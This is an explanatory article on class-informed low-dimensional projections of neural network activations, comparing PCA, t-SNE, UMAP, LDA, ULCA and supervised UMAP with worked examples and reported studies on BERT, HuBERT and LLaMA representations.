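# Class-informed low-dimensional projections of neural network representations

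## What is being projected, and what a flat picture must leave out

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or text, through a series of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list that one layer produces for one input is an activation vector. It often has hundreds or thousands of entries, so each input corresponds to a point in a space with that many dimensions. To see how the points are arranged, researchers reduce the vectors to two or three dimensions and draw a scatter plot.

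Most projection methods use only the activation vectors. A class-informed projection (also called supervised dimensionality reduction) uses both the vectors and a set of labels, so a point's label helps determine its position. Colouring by label, in contrast, happens after the positions are fixed and cannot change them. Using labels to position the points usually makes the groups easier to see, but it can also make them look more separate than they are in the network.

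### From inputs to a table

A projection starts from a table with one row per point and one column per number in the vector. For example, in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2016) ran 2,000 test images through a trained image classifier and recorded the activations of the last hidden layer, which had 1,000 units. This produced a table of 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns, plus a label for the object or digit in each image.

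The choice of layer matters because the same images can be arranged quite differently at different depths. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* that work on the main body of image models mostly targets the top layers, because these are thought more likely to carry meaning.

Projecting a language model's representations also requires choosing which vectors to use for each text. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one vector per token. A projection can use the last token's vector, an average over tokens, or every token's vector as its own row. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) kept every token's vector for two older language models, GPT-2 and LLaMA. They used 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 passages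 of 2,048 tokens for LLaMA, giving 131,072 token positions for each model. Each block of these networks contains an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. For each component, they recorded the result of the normalisation step before it, its output, and the running total after that output was added, giving six vectors per token position in every block.

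One set of LLaMA plots drew only on the attention and MLP outputs of the 22 middle blocks and excluded the first token position, which still left 90,068 vectors per passage and about 5.8 million in all. No scatter plot can show that many points legibly, so the plots show a sample or an average.

The analyst also chooses the labels. They can come from people (the digit in the photograph), from the network's prediction, or from the record of where a vector came from, such as "attention" or "MLP". The same table can include all three. Unlike an ordinary projection, a class-informed one generally changes with the choice of label.

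### Classes and clusters

A class is a group of inputs that share a label. A cluster is a group of points that lie close together and apart from the others, whatever their labels. It is easy to slide from one to the other, and a made-up table of eight photographs shows why that is a mistake. Suppose the layer has only two units:

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | cat (day) |
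| 2 | 1 | 1 | cat (day) |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | cat (night) |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | cat (night) |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | dog |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | fox |
| 7 | 5 | 10 | fox |
| 8 | 6 | 10 | dog |

The three animal classes form three clusters, but the clusters don't match the classes. The cats split into two clusters, day and night, with a gap of 9 between them. The dogs and foxes merge into one cluster, in which no two points are more than about 1.4 apart. Counting the clusters would not reveal the split or the merger.

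In real data, one class can form several clusters, and several classes can share one. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Classes are not Clusters* that labels need not match the geometry of the data, since they may come from an outside source that has little to do with the measured features. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) describes a dataset in which the class "abnormal" occupies two separate dense regions. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) describes a dataset with six labels and perhaps three clusters. One class is fairly well separated, two others mix together, and the remaining three do too.

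### Drawing the table without labels

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest way to flatten the table. It looks for the direction along which the points spread out most. Write xᵢ for the activation vector of input i, μ for the mean of all n vectors, and w for a direction of length 1. The first principal component is the w that maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ (w · (xᵢ − μ))²

which is the variance of the points along w. The second component maximises the same quantity among directions at right angles to the first. The plot then shows each input's coordinates along these two directions. (Ning and colleagues skip the subtraction of μ, so that the origin of the space keeps its place in the picture.)

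PCA measures how much of the variance a projection discards, and for activation vectors this can be nearly all of it. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two principal components captured 6.6% of the variance, compared with 49.1% for a dataset of gene activity in mouse brain cells after the usual preprocessing.

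t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, works on neighbourhoods. For each point it turns the distances to the other points into probabilities, high for close points and almost zero for remote ones. It does the same for the points in the plane, then moves those points around until the two sets of probabilities agree as well as possible. The catch is that t-SNE adjusts its idea of "close" separately at each point, according to how crowded the surroundings are, so a tight group and a loose group can come out looking alike. *t-viSNE* (2020) gives an example with three five-dimensional clusters of different spread, which t-SNE draws at roughly the same size. Gaps are no safer than sizes, and *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) contains a proof that strongly and very weakly separated data can yield the same well-clustered plot.

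UMAP (McInnes and colleagues, 2018) first links each point to its k nearest neighbours and weights each link. The nearest neighbour gets weight 1 however far away it is, and the other weights fall off with distance at a rate that makes each point's weights sum to log₂ k. With k = 16, the sum is 4 whether the point is in a dense region or isolated, so most information about absolute distance is lost at this stage. UMAP then arranges the points in the plane by making linked points attract each other and randomly sampled pairs repel. A small k brings out fine detail and a large k the broad layout, while the min-dist setting controls how tightly points can pack. UMAP's clusters look more compact than t-SNE's, which de Bodt and colleagues attribute to UMAP's stronger attraction between points.

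t-SNE and UMAP both aim to keep nearby points close together, but neither guarantees that the distances between clusters are meaningful. People interpret those distances anyway. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers to check how widespread the misuse was and interviewed researchers about why it happens. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) likewise found that analysts commonly interpret distances between clusters in projections that do not preserve them.

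### False and missed neighbours

A plot can get a point's neighbourhood wrong in two ways. For a chosen number k, a false neighbour is among the point's k nearest neighbours in the plot but not in the original space, and a missed neighbour is among the k nearest in the original space but not in the plot.

The eight photographs show both. The two units in that table are uncorrelated, so the principal components are the units themselves, and unit 2 carries 62% of the variance. Reducing the table to one dimension with PCA therefore keeps unit 2 and drops unit 1. Photographs 1 and 4, which were 11 apart, then land on the same point. With k = 1, photograph 1 gains photograph 4 as a false neighbour and loses photograph 2, its real nearest neighbour, as a missed one.

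PCA projects points at right angles onto a plane, which can shorten the distance between two points but can't lengthen it. Two points that are far apart in a PCA plot are therefore also far apart in the data, but two that look close may not be. t-SNE and UMAP can make points look either closer together or farther apart than they are.

The appendix to the ICLR Blogposts (2026) version of Ning and colleagues' study has an example of false closeness. Some UMAP plots of LLaMA vectors had a few stray points far from everything else. The researchers traced one to a full stop in a passage of recipes and others to vertical bars in a different passage. These points almost overlapped in the plot, but in the original space the cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) between the full stop and one of the bars was about 0.08, compared with about 0.9 among the bars.

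Counting false and missed neighbours can fail to detect exaggerated gaps between groups. If a method moves two already separate groups further apart, every point can keep the same neighbours while the groups look much more distinct. This matters for class-informed projections because many of them widen these gaps.

### Plots of hidden activity, then and now

Rauber and colleagues treated such plots as evidence and then checked some of that evidence. They ran t-SNE without labels, coloured the points by class, and scored each plot by its neighbourhood hit, which is the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours in the plot that belong to the same class as the point.

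On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with four hidden layers scored 98.36% after training. With random, untrained weights, the same network scored 83.78%, not far below the 89.12% for the raw pixels. Rauber and colleagues reasoned that the labels could not have produced this separation, since t-SNE never received them, so the untrained layer must have kept much of the structure of the images. That argument is sound for t-SNE but not for a class-informed projection, where the labels are a possible cause of any separation.

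The same study contains real cases of both mismatches between class and cluster. In its plots of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, each digit class seemed to form two clusters. On inspection, one held dark digits on light backgrounds and the other held light digits on dark backgrounds. The researchers then converted the images to edge maps, which remove this difference, and retrained the networks. The double clusters disappeared, and accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the plainer network and 0.65 for a convolutional one. I put more weight on this retraining than on the original plot.

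On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the clusters overlapped instead. The neighbourhood hit was only 53.43%, although the network classified 78.7% of the plotted images correctly. So classes can overlap in the picture even when the network can usually tell them apart. Rauber and colleagues also warned that these methods offer few guarantees and that a different random start might add or remove outliers, though they thought the main patterns were very unlikely to be artefacts.

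The work on GPT-2 and LLaMA applies the same approach to language models. Its main finding is that in the middle blocks, attention outputs and MLP outputs occupy different regions. The PCA plots are weaker evidence for this than they look, because Ning and colleagues averaged the vectors over all passages before plotting them, and averages scatter less than individual vectors. They did not average the vectors for UMAP. They fitted it to 100,000 vectors and plotted a separate random sample of 500,000, and the separation appeared in every run, including those with stray outliers.

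### Why analysts add labels

PCA finds the largest variation in a layer, which often has nothing to do with what the analyst is studying. Suppose the analyst wants to know how the network handles day and night in the earlier photographs. Unit 1 separates the cats perfectly by time of day, but PCA ranks unit 2 first because the difference between cats and the other animals is larger. The one-dimensional plot therefore doesn't show the difference between day and night.

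Ning and colleagues ran into this problem repeatedly. Vectors at the first token position are so long that they can hide the structure among the others. Vectors from later layers are also longer than those from earlier ones, and without correction this difference dominates the plot. Ning and colleagues dropped the first position or rescaled every vector to length 1, and they averaged over variation they did not want to see. These manual fixes work when the analyst knows which variation to remove.

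Labels let the analyst avoid this problem by specifying the distinction of interest and leaving the method to find directions or positions that show it. According to de Bodt and colleagues, statisticians made two-dimensional plots with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the classic class-informed method, before they made them with PCA.

A class-informed projection aims to show the structure of the data and to separate the classes. A plot can often do both when the classes already form clusters. De Bodt and colleagues note that the two aims may conflict when something other than the labels drives the most prominent structure, and the conflict is sharpest when classes overlap in the original space.

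In the dog and fox example, each animal's two nearest neighbours belong to the other species. A faithful plot leaves the four points mixed together, which makes it useless for seeing how dogs and foxes differ. A plot with the dogs on one side and the foxes on the other looks much better, but it has to make the two dogs false neighbours of each other and push at least one fox off each dog's list of nearest neighbours. The usual practice of scoring plots by how well the classes separate would favour the second plot, a bias that Jeon, Kuo and colleagues criticise. No arrangement of these four points can both preserve the neighbours and separate the classes, so a method that uses labels has to trade one against the other. Many such methods let the analyst set the balance with a parameter.

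## Linear projections between PCA and discriminant analysis

The simplest methods with such a parameter are linear, so each axis of the plot is a fixed weighted sum of the activations. PCA on the class means lies between PCA and LDA, and some parameters change the projection from PCA only as far as PCA on the class means, although they appear to reach LDA.

### Splitting the scatter

Suppose the table has n points in C classes, with nⱼ points and mean μⱼ in class j. A point can differ from the overall mean μ for two reasons: it differs from its class mean, and its class mean differs from μ. Three scatter matrices separate these contributions:

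- within-class scatter: S_W = (1/n) Σⱼ Σᵢ (xᵢ − μⱼ)(xᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ, where i runs over the points of class j
- between-class scatter: S_B = (1/n) Σⱼ nⱼ (μⱼ − μ)(μⱼ − μ)ᵀ
- total scatter: S_T = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ = S_W + S_B

PCA chooses the unit vector w that maximises the variance wᵀS_T w. The other two matrices give the parts of this variance within and between classes, but PCA does not distinguish between the two parts.

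For the eight photographs, with the classes cat, dog and fox, the total variance along unit 1 is 12.75. All of it lies within classes, because the three class means are equal there (5.5). Along unit 2 the total is 20.5, of which 20.25 lies between classes. If day cats and night cats are given separate labels, the activations don't change, so the total along unit 1 is still 12.75. But 12.5 of it moves from S_W to S_B, because the gap between day and night now counts as a difference between classes instead of spread within one.

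### Linear discriminant analysis

LDA looks for directions along which the class means are far apart compared with the spread inside the classes. For a single axis it maximises

J(w) = wᵀS_B w / wᵀS_W w

Doubling w leaves J unchanged, so it is enough to fix the denominator at 1 and maximise the numerator. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, setting the derivative of wᵀS_B w − λ(wᵀS_W w − 1) to zero gives

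S_B w = λ S_W w

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem (the ordinary kind has only λw on the right). Multiplying both sides by wᵀ shows that λ equals J(w), so the best axis is the solution with the largest λ, and later axes follow in decreasing order of λ. With two classes, S_B w always lies along the difference d between the class means, so the solution is proportional to S_W⁻¹d.

LDA has at most C − 1 axes that separate the means of C classes, because the deviations μⱼ − μ, weighted by class size, add up to zero. The ten digits of MNIST give nine axes, of which a two-dimensional plot shows two. Two classes give only one axis, so their projection is better shown as a histogram than as a scatter plot. LDA can also have fewer than C − 1 axes. In the photograph example, dogs and foxes have the same mean, (5.5, 9.5), which no linear projection can separate, so the three class means lie on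 a line and LDA has a single axis.

Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley (2019), in *Roweis Discriminant Analysis*, put S_T in the numerator instead of S_B. Since S_T = S_W + S_B, this adds exactly 1 to the ratio and leaves the order of the axes unchanged. They then count up to n − 1 axes, or one per unit if there are fewer units. But every axis beyond the usual C − 1 has a ratio of exactly 1, so the class means coincide along it, and the choice among these tied axes is arbitrary. In a two-class scatter plot made this way, only the first axis is informative, and the second is chosen arbitrarily.

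### PCA on the class means

A simpler way to use labels is to run PCA on the C class means. With classes of equal size, this gives the leading eigenvectors of S_B. Like LDA, it gives at most C − 1 axes, but it ignores within-class spread. For two classes, its only axis is the mean difference d, whereas LDA's is S_W⁻¹d. The two axes have the same direction when the within-class spread is the same in every direction.

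For an example where they disagree, take two equal classes in two dimensions whose means differ by (2, 2). Inside each class the variance is 1 along x and 9 along y, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The table gives each method's best single axis as an angle from x:

| Method | Angle of the axis | Gap between class means | Gap in within-class standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
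| PCA | 83° | 2.23 | 0.75 |
| PCA on class means | 45° | 2.83 | 1.26 |
| LDA | 6° | 2.21 | 2.11 |

PCA on the class means finds the axis with the widest gap between the means. The gap is narrower on the LDA axis, but the classes overlap least there because they are much tighter along x.

### Mixing total and between-class scatter

One way to move from PCA towards the labels is to find the leading eigenvectors of

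(1 − a)·S_T + a·S_B

for some a between 0 and 1. At a = 0 this is PCA. Because S_T contains S_B, the mix equals S_B + (1 − a)·S_W, so raising a simply turns down the within-class scatter.

The best axis can change abruptly with a. For two equal classes centered at x = −1 and x = +1, again with within-class variance 1 along x and 9 along y, the total variance is 2 along x and 9 along y, and the between-class variance is 1 along x and 0 along y. The mixed score is therefore 2 − a for x and 9(1 − a) for y, and the two are equal at a = 0.875. The best axis is y, along which the classes overlap completely, until a reaches 0.875, and x above that, with no gradual rotation between them. An analyst would see the same one-dimensional plot at a = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, then a completely different one at 0.9.

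The jump is this abrupt because the mean difference lies exactly along one of the axes of the within-class spread. If the mean difference is (2, 0.2) instead, the axis passes through the intermediate angles, but quickly, going from 81° from x at a = 0.8 to 9° at a = 0.95. With real activations, a small change in a could therefore replace most of what one axis of the plot shows, and someone who tries only a few widely spaced values of a could miss the change.

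At a = 1, only the between-class scatter S_B remains, so the mix becomes PCA on the class means, which generally differs from LDA. Both methods give the x-axis in the example with means at ±1, so the difference doesn't show there. When the mean difference is (2, 2), the mix's axis turns smoothly from 83° to 45° as a increases to 1, and it stays far from LDA's axis at 6°.

Ghojogh and colleagues use a parameter of this type, r₁, to mix S_T with a term built from the similarities between labels. Suppose the similarity is 1 for two points of the same class and 0 otherwise, and each class has m points. The label term is then m times S_B, and the jump in the ±1 example occurs at r₁ = 7/(m + 7). With 100 points per class that is about 0.07, although the geometry is the same. A setting such as 0.5 can therefore weight the labels differently in different methods, or even at different sample sizes.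 Their version also works with numeric labels, such as ratings, because the label term needs only similarities, whereas S_W requires classes.

### Adding a ridge

The other common parameter changes the denominator of LDA. A ridge replaces S_W with S_W + gI, where I is the identity matrix, which adds g to the within-class variance in every direction. Analysts often add a ridge to keep S_W⁻¹ numerically stable when some directions have almost no within-class variance, but it also changes the direction of the LDA axis.

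In the example with mean difference (2, 2), the best axis is proportional to (2/(1 + g), 2/(9 + g)). Its angle from x is 6° at g = 0, 27° at g = 7, and approaches 45° as g grows. A large ridge therefore turns the axis toward the mean difference, which is still 38° short of PCA's axis. As *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (Jung, 2016) explains, a very large ridge makes the denominator practically the same for every direction, so only the between-class variance in the numerator matters. With more than two classes, the same limit gives the leading eigenvectors of S_B.

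Ghojogh and colleagues seem to contradict this. Their second parameter, r₂, replaces S_W by r₂S_W + (1 − r₂)I, which is a ridge with g = (1 − r₂)/r₂. When r₁ = 0, lowering r₂ from 1 to 0 takes their method from LDA to PCA. The explanation is the numerator, where they have S_T instead of S_B. That choice makes no difference without a ridge, but a large one with it:

| Ridge g | Angle with S_B in the numerator | Angle with S_T in the numerator |
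| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6° | 6° |
| 1 | 11° | 24° |
| 7 | 27° | 72° |
| very large | 45° | 83° |

Anyone who reports a "regularised LDA" plot should therefore say which numerator it used. The value of g isn't enough.

Ghojogh and colleagues also average r₁ and r₂ into a single "supervision level" between 0 and 1. With equal-sized classes and the same-or-different label similarity, both LDA and PCA on the class means have a level of 0.5, although they are 39° apart in this example, so readers can learn little about the plot from the average. In that setting, r₁ has no effect on the LDA axes when r₂ = 1, because adding a multiple of S_W to the numerator shifts and rescales every ratio in the same way.

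Jung offers a single parameter, γ, that passes through all three methods. For two classes it maximises a product,

(wᵀS_B w)·(wᵀS_T w)^(γ−1), with w of length 1

When γ is close to 0, this is LDA (as long as S_W has an inverse). At γ = 1, the second factor disappears, leaving the mean difference. As γ grows, the axis approaches the PCA axis. For the mean difference (2, 2), the angle is 20° at γ = 0.5, 45° at γ = 1 and 62° at γ = 2.

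The product also removes the jump from the ±1 example. There the axis stays at x until γ reaches 9/7, or about 1.29, and then turns gradually, reaching 37° at γ = 2. The abrupt change at a = 0.875 was thus a consequence of adding the matrices, not of a break in the data. (Jung proves that directions on this path are generally ridge solutions, with a negative ridge for γ above 1. The proof excludes cases where the mean difference is at right angles to the first principal component, as it is here.)

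Jung applied the method to the activity of 2,530 genes in 56 patients with four subtypes of lung cancer. PCA already separated the subtypes visibly, and lowering γ gradually tightened them. At γ = 0 each subtype shrank to a single point, which can happen whenever there are fewer data points than dimensions. Jung suggests looking at several values of γ when exploring data, which seems wise for any of these parameters.

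### Distances in an LDA plot

De Bodt and colleagues consider PCA plots particularly easy to interpret, partly because the projection is orthogonal. A standard LDA projection generally isn't. The constraint wᵀS_W w = 1 sets the length of each axis, and any two axes satisfy w₁ᵀS_W w₂ = 0, which makes them perpendicular after the space is rescaled by the within-class scatter. In the original activation space they can meet at another angle, although the plot draws them as perpendicular.

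One unit on such a plot is one within-class standard deviation. If LDA kept every dimension, the distance between two points x and x′ on the plot would be

√((x − x′)ᵀ S_W⁻¹ (x − x′))

If the within-class variance is 1 along x and 9 along y, rescaling makes a step of 3 along y as long as a step of 1 along x. The direction (1, 3), which is 72° from the x-axis, would then appear at 45°. Rescaling also makes the classes look round on average, whatever their shape in the activations.

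Unlike PCA, LDA can lengthen distances. If the within-class variance along some direction is 0.01, LDA stretches that direction tenfold, so a wide gap on the plot can correspond to a small difference in the activations.

Fujiwara, Kwon and Ma (2019), in *Supporting Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction Results with Contrastive Learning*, found a related effect when they used LDA to separate one MNIST digit from all the others. The pixels with the largest weights were mostly near the edge of the image, where the other digits rarely have strokes. They warn that LDA can rank a feature highly even when it varies little within the target digit and not at all elsewhere. Such a feature distinguishes the classes but may have little to do with what the digit usually looks like.

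The rescaling is suitable for judging how well a linear classifier could separate the classes, because a classifier can also give a small activation a large weight. It is unsuitable for judging how far apart the network places two inputs. The analyst can show those distances a little better by keeping the plane that LDA found and drawing it with two perpendicular axes of length 1. The projection is then orthogonal, so it can shrink distances but not stretch them.

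### Separate weights for each class

ULCA (unified linear comparative analysis), presented by Fujiwara, Wei and colleagues (2021) in *Interactive Dimensionality Reduction for Comparative Analysis*, combines LDA with contrastive PCA. It keeps the axes perpendicular and lets the analyst weight each class separately. Contrastive PCA finds directions w along which a target group varies a lot and a background group varies little. It maximises wᵀ(C_target − α·C_background)w, where C_target and C_background are the groups' covariance matrices and α sets the penalty on background variance. In a mouse protein dataset that Fujiwara, Kwon and Ma reproduce from earlier work, mice with and without Down syndrome overlapped at α = 0. Clear differences appeared at α = 1.7, and at α = 36.7 the mice with Down syndrome split into two groups.

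For ULCA, let Cⱼ be the covariance inside class j and let Bⱼ = (μⱼ − μ)(μⱼ − μ)ᵀ. With the axes as the columns of a matrix M, the method maximises

tr(MᵀC₀M) / tr(MᵀC₁M), where C₀ = Σⱼ tⱼCⱼ + Σⱼ bⱼBⱼ and C₁ = Σⱼ kⱼCⱼ

The trace, tr, adds up the variance along the axes. Every weight lies between 0 and 1:

- The target weight tⱼ rewards directions along which class j spreads out.
- The background weight kⱼ penalises that spread, so a higher value makes class j more compact relative to the others.
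- The between-class weight bⱼ rewards directions that move the mean of class j away from the overall mean.

The methods above are special cases. Setting all kⱼ and bⱼ to 1 and all tⱼ to 0 gives a form of LDA. With classes of equal size, setting all tⱼ and bⱼ to 1 and all kⱼ to 0 gives PCA, and setting only the bⱼ to 1 gives PCA on the class means. When all kⱼ are 0, the identity matrix replaces C₁ so that the ratio still exists. An optional ridge term in each matrix can stabilise the result. The analyst can optimise the ratio automatically or fix a trade-off α by hand and maximise tr(Mᵀ(C₀ − αC₁)M). A larger α reduces the background spread more.

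This form of LDA gives the same result as the standard one for a single axis but can choose a different plane for two. Suppose three perpendicular directions have between-class variances of 10, 50 and 4 and within-class variances of 1, 10 and 1. Standard LDA ranks the directions by their individual ratios of between-class to within-class variance (10, 5 and 4) and takes the first two. ULCA adds up each kind of variance across a pair of directions before taking the ratio. The first two directions give 60/11, or about 5.5, while the first and third give 14/2 = 7, so ULCA picks the first and third. Two programs that offer "LDA" can therefore produce different plots of the same data.

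Fujiwara and colleagues demonstrated the weights on 178 wines from three grape varieties, each with 13 measurements. The LDA setting separated the three varieties clearly, mainly by their flavanoid and proline levels. When the weights favoured a large spread in one variety and a small spread in the other two, the resulting axis depended mostly on colour intensity.

The analyst can also drag a group to a new position on the screen, and the program searches for weights that come as close as possible to that layout. When the researchers dragged one cultivar onto another, the new projection placed those two close together and the third far away. The same 178 wines can therefore appear as three groups or as two, and both plots are orthogonal projections of the data. Because the method is this flexible, a reader needs the weights to know whether two overlapping groups are similar overall or only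 along the axes the analyst asked for.

### How well LDA and class means capture a concept

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compared LDA, PCA on class means and three other methods on real networks. They studied gender and profession in BERT, a language model, and phones (speech sounds) and speaker identity in HuBERT, a speech model. Each method used labels to estimate a subspace for the concept, such as a single axis for gender. They then trained one linear classifier to predict the concept from the part of the vectors inside the subspace, and another to predict it from the part outside. They call the first classifier's accuracy retention and the second's leakage. A subspace that contains all the information about a concept has high retention and low leakage. To test whether the subspaces generalise, they used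 separate data to estimate the subspace, train the classifiers and measure accuracy.

The table gives retention / leakage in per cent for BERT before fine-tuning. LEACE is designed to erase a concept from a representation.

| Concept | Majority-class guess | Full vectors | LDA | PCA on class means | LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 53.5 | 99.1 | 99.3 / 99.0 | 99.2 / 58.2 | 99.3 / 58.6 |
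| Profession | 30.0 | 74.7 | 76.0 / 63.0 | 72.2 / 29.8 | 76.0 / 30.0 |
| Phones | 7.8 | 87.8 | 82.5 / 86.0 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 82.6 / 29.6 |
| Speakers | 2.7 | 79.9 | 48.8 / 63.6 | 18.1 / 54.3 | 48.9 / 54.4 |

Naowarat and colleagues rank LEACE best overall. LDA matches it on retention but has very high leakage. PCA on the class means has much lower leakage but often lower retention. After BERT was fine-tuned to predict professions, the method's retention for gender fell to 73.6%, compared with 95.9% for LDA. Logistic regression has high leakage, like LDA. A method based on the covariance between vectors and labels scores almost the same as PCA on the class means, as expected, since the covariance with a class label is proportional to μⱼ − μ.

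The example with mean difference (2, 2) shows why LDA leaks class information. Its axis is at 6°, so removing that axis leaves the direction at 96°, where the class means are still 0.59 within-class standard deviations apart. Removing the mean difference, at 45°, leaves no gap between the means. The mean difference is therefore the better direction to remove, even though LDA's axis is better for predicting the class. LEACE measures the class signal along the LDA directions and subtracts it along the directions of the class means, which is why, in the table, its retention matches LDA's and its leakage matches that of the class means to within half a percentage point.

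PCA on the class means also leaves more phone information in the speaker subspace than LDA does. A phone classifier using that subspace had an error rate of 38.7% with PCA and 88.3% with LDA, close to the 92.2% from guessing. A class-mean plot coloured by speaker could therefore contain much variation related to speech sounds. LDA suppresses this variation because it counts as within-class scatter.

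These results come from linear classifiers and two models, and most of the subspaces have far more than two dimensions, so they can't be used directly to rank scatter plots. Speaker scores are also low for every method, partly because the test used different speakers from those used to estimate the subspace. The gender result is still a useful warning for anyone reading an LDA plot, because it shows that an axis can separate classes almost perfectly without containing all of the network's information about them. The LDA axis alone predicted gender with 99.3% accuracy, and the vectors without that axis predicted it with 99.0%.

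## Using labels to change distances and neighbour links

A linear projection can separate classes only if some linear direction separates them. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP can map the data nonlinearly, but they have no scatter matrices to reweight. To include labels in a nonlinear plot, analysts often use them to change the distances between activation vectors, or the links between neighbours, before running an ordinary layout method.

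Isomap links each point to its nearest neighbours, measures the distance between two points as the length of the shortest route along the links, and arranges the points in a plane so that their distances match the route lengths. Before linking the points, Supervised Isomap uses class labels to shorten distances within a class relative to distances between classes, so the routes tend to stay inside one class.

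A small change to the distances can change which animals are nearest neighbours, as the dogs and foxes from the table of photographs show. Each dog is 1 away from both foxes and about 1.4 away from the other dog. Adding 1 to every distance between a dog and a fox raises those distances to 2, so each animal's nearest neighbour is then one of its own species. A layout method could reproduce these new distances quite accurately and still misrepresent the activations.

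### How supervised UMAP weights its links

Supervised UMAP leaves the distances alone and changes the links. McInnes, in *Source code for umap.umap_*, part of the Python program umap-learn, implements it in six steps:

1. Find each point's nearest neighbours among the activation vectors. The setting n_neighbors (k below) has a default of 15 and counts the point itself, so each point gets 14 others.
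2. Give the link from point i to its neighbour j the weight exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ). Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σᵢ is whatever value makes the weights add up to log₂ k.
3. Merge the two directions. If the link has weight a one way and b the other, it gets a + b − ab.
4. Multiply every link between different classes by exp(−2.5/(1 − w)), where w is the setting target_weight. Links within a class keep their weight.
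5. Divide each point's links by the strongest of them, so that the strongest is 1 again, and merge the two directions a second time.
6. Delete the very weak links and lay out the points as in ordinary UMAP.

Labels enter only at step 4, after the program has chosen the neighbours. They can weaken a link but can't create one. If a network puts daytime and night-time images of cats so far apart that no link joins them, the label "cat" won't bring them together.

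*A Comparative Study of UMAP and Other Dimensionality Reduction Methods* (Zhang, Ding and Jin, 2026) puts the label step before the first merge and leaves out the renormalisation in step 5. The omission matters because step 5 can completely cancel the effect of the labels.

### What target_weight does

The table tracks one link between two points of different classes. The link had full strength (1) before step 4, and each point is assumed to also have a full-strength link to another point in its own class.

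| target_weight | Factor in step 4 | Weight after step 5 | Fate in step 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.082 | 0.157 | kept |
| 0.25 | 0.036 | 0.070 | kept |
| 0.5 (default) | 0.0067 | 0.013 | kept |
| 0.6 | 0.0019 | 0.0039 | deleted if there are more than 10,000 points |
| 0.75 | 0.00005 | 0.00009 | deleted |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | deleted |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | deleted |

A target_weight of 0 therefore still cuts this link to about a sixth of its strength, and the only way to get a plot unaffected by the labels is to run the program without them. umap-learn's *UMAP API Guide* accurately describes 0 as weighting "predominantly on data". It also describes the default of 0.5 as balancing data and labels equally, which is hard to reconcile with a factor of 0.0067.

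The deletions in step 6 also limit the useful range of w. The program drops any link weaker than the strongest link divided by the number of passes the layout makes over the data. By default it makes 500 passes for up to 10,000 points and 200 for more, so the cut-offs are 0.002 and 0.005. Under the assumptions of the table, even a full-strength link between classes disappears once w exceeds about 0.64 for a small dataset or 0.58 for a large one. Raising w from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore changes nothing for pairs in different classes. An analyst who compares plots at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 may conclude that the picture is robust to the setting, even though two of the three runs used nearly the same links.

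Damrich and Hamprecht's *On UMAP's True Loss Function* suggests that even a link of weight 0.013 can affect the layout. UMAP picks links in proportion to their weight and pulls the two ends together. After each pull, it pushes one end away from a few randomly chosen points. In a large dataset, any particular pair rarely comes up in this random draw, so the repulsion between two given points is tiny. For 86,024 worm cells, the weight of this repulsion was never above 0.0043, whereas UMAP's published objective implies a value close to 1 for nearly all pairs. When the researchers inverted the link weights, so that strong links became weak, the plot looked much the same. They conclude that the layout mostly reflects which links exist, and that the strength of those links has little effect.

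This suggests that deleting the links between two classes may change a supervised plot more than weakening them does. At the default setting, the link in the table pulls its ends together only two or three times in 200 passes, compared with 200 times for a full-strength link. That pull is slight, but after deletion only the classes' starting positions keep them near each other.

Supplying labels also changes links between points of the same class. The second merge raises a within-class link of 0.5 to 0.75, and would do so even if every point had the same label.

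### When the labels have no effect

Step 5 exists because UMAP assumes that every point is fully connected to at least one neighbour. As a side effect, it can undo step 4 for points whose neighbours all belong to other classes. For example, if the data contains only the four dog and fox photographs and n_neighbors = 3, each animal's two neighbours are of the other species, so every link crosses between classes. Step 4 multiplies all the links by the same factor and step 5 divides that factor out, so the four points end up with exactly the links they would have had without labels.

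Zhang and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment. For data with a numeric response, they treated every distinct value as its own class, so that every link joined two different classes. The test error was 7.91, compared with 7.92 for UMAP without labels, and the two errors were similarly close on the other datasets. They attributed this to every response having equal weight. In the code, the renormalisation step cancels any penalty applied equally to all links.

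In a more ordinary dataset, this happens to single points that lie deep inside another class. They keep their links to that class and stay there. This probably explains the "stray noise" in umap-learn's *UMAP for Supervised Dimension Reduction and Metric Learning*, where a few points sit outside their class in an otherwise cleanly separated plot. These points are worth inspecting because the labels did not move them.

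At w = 1 the factor is exactly 0, so a point with no link to its own class loses all its links, and the program gives it no coordinates. The plot then shows perfectly separated classes but leaves out these points, which are the worst exceptions.

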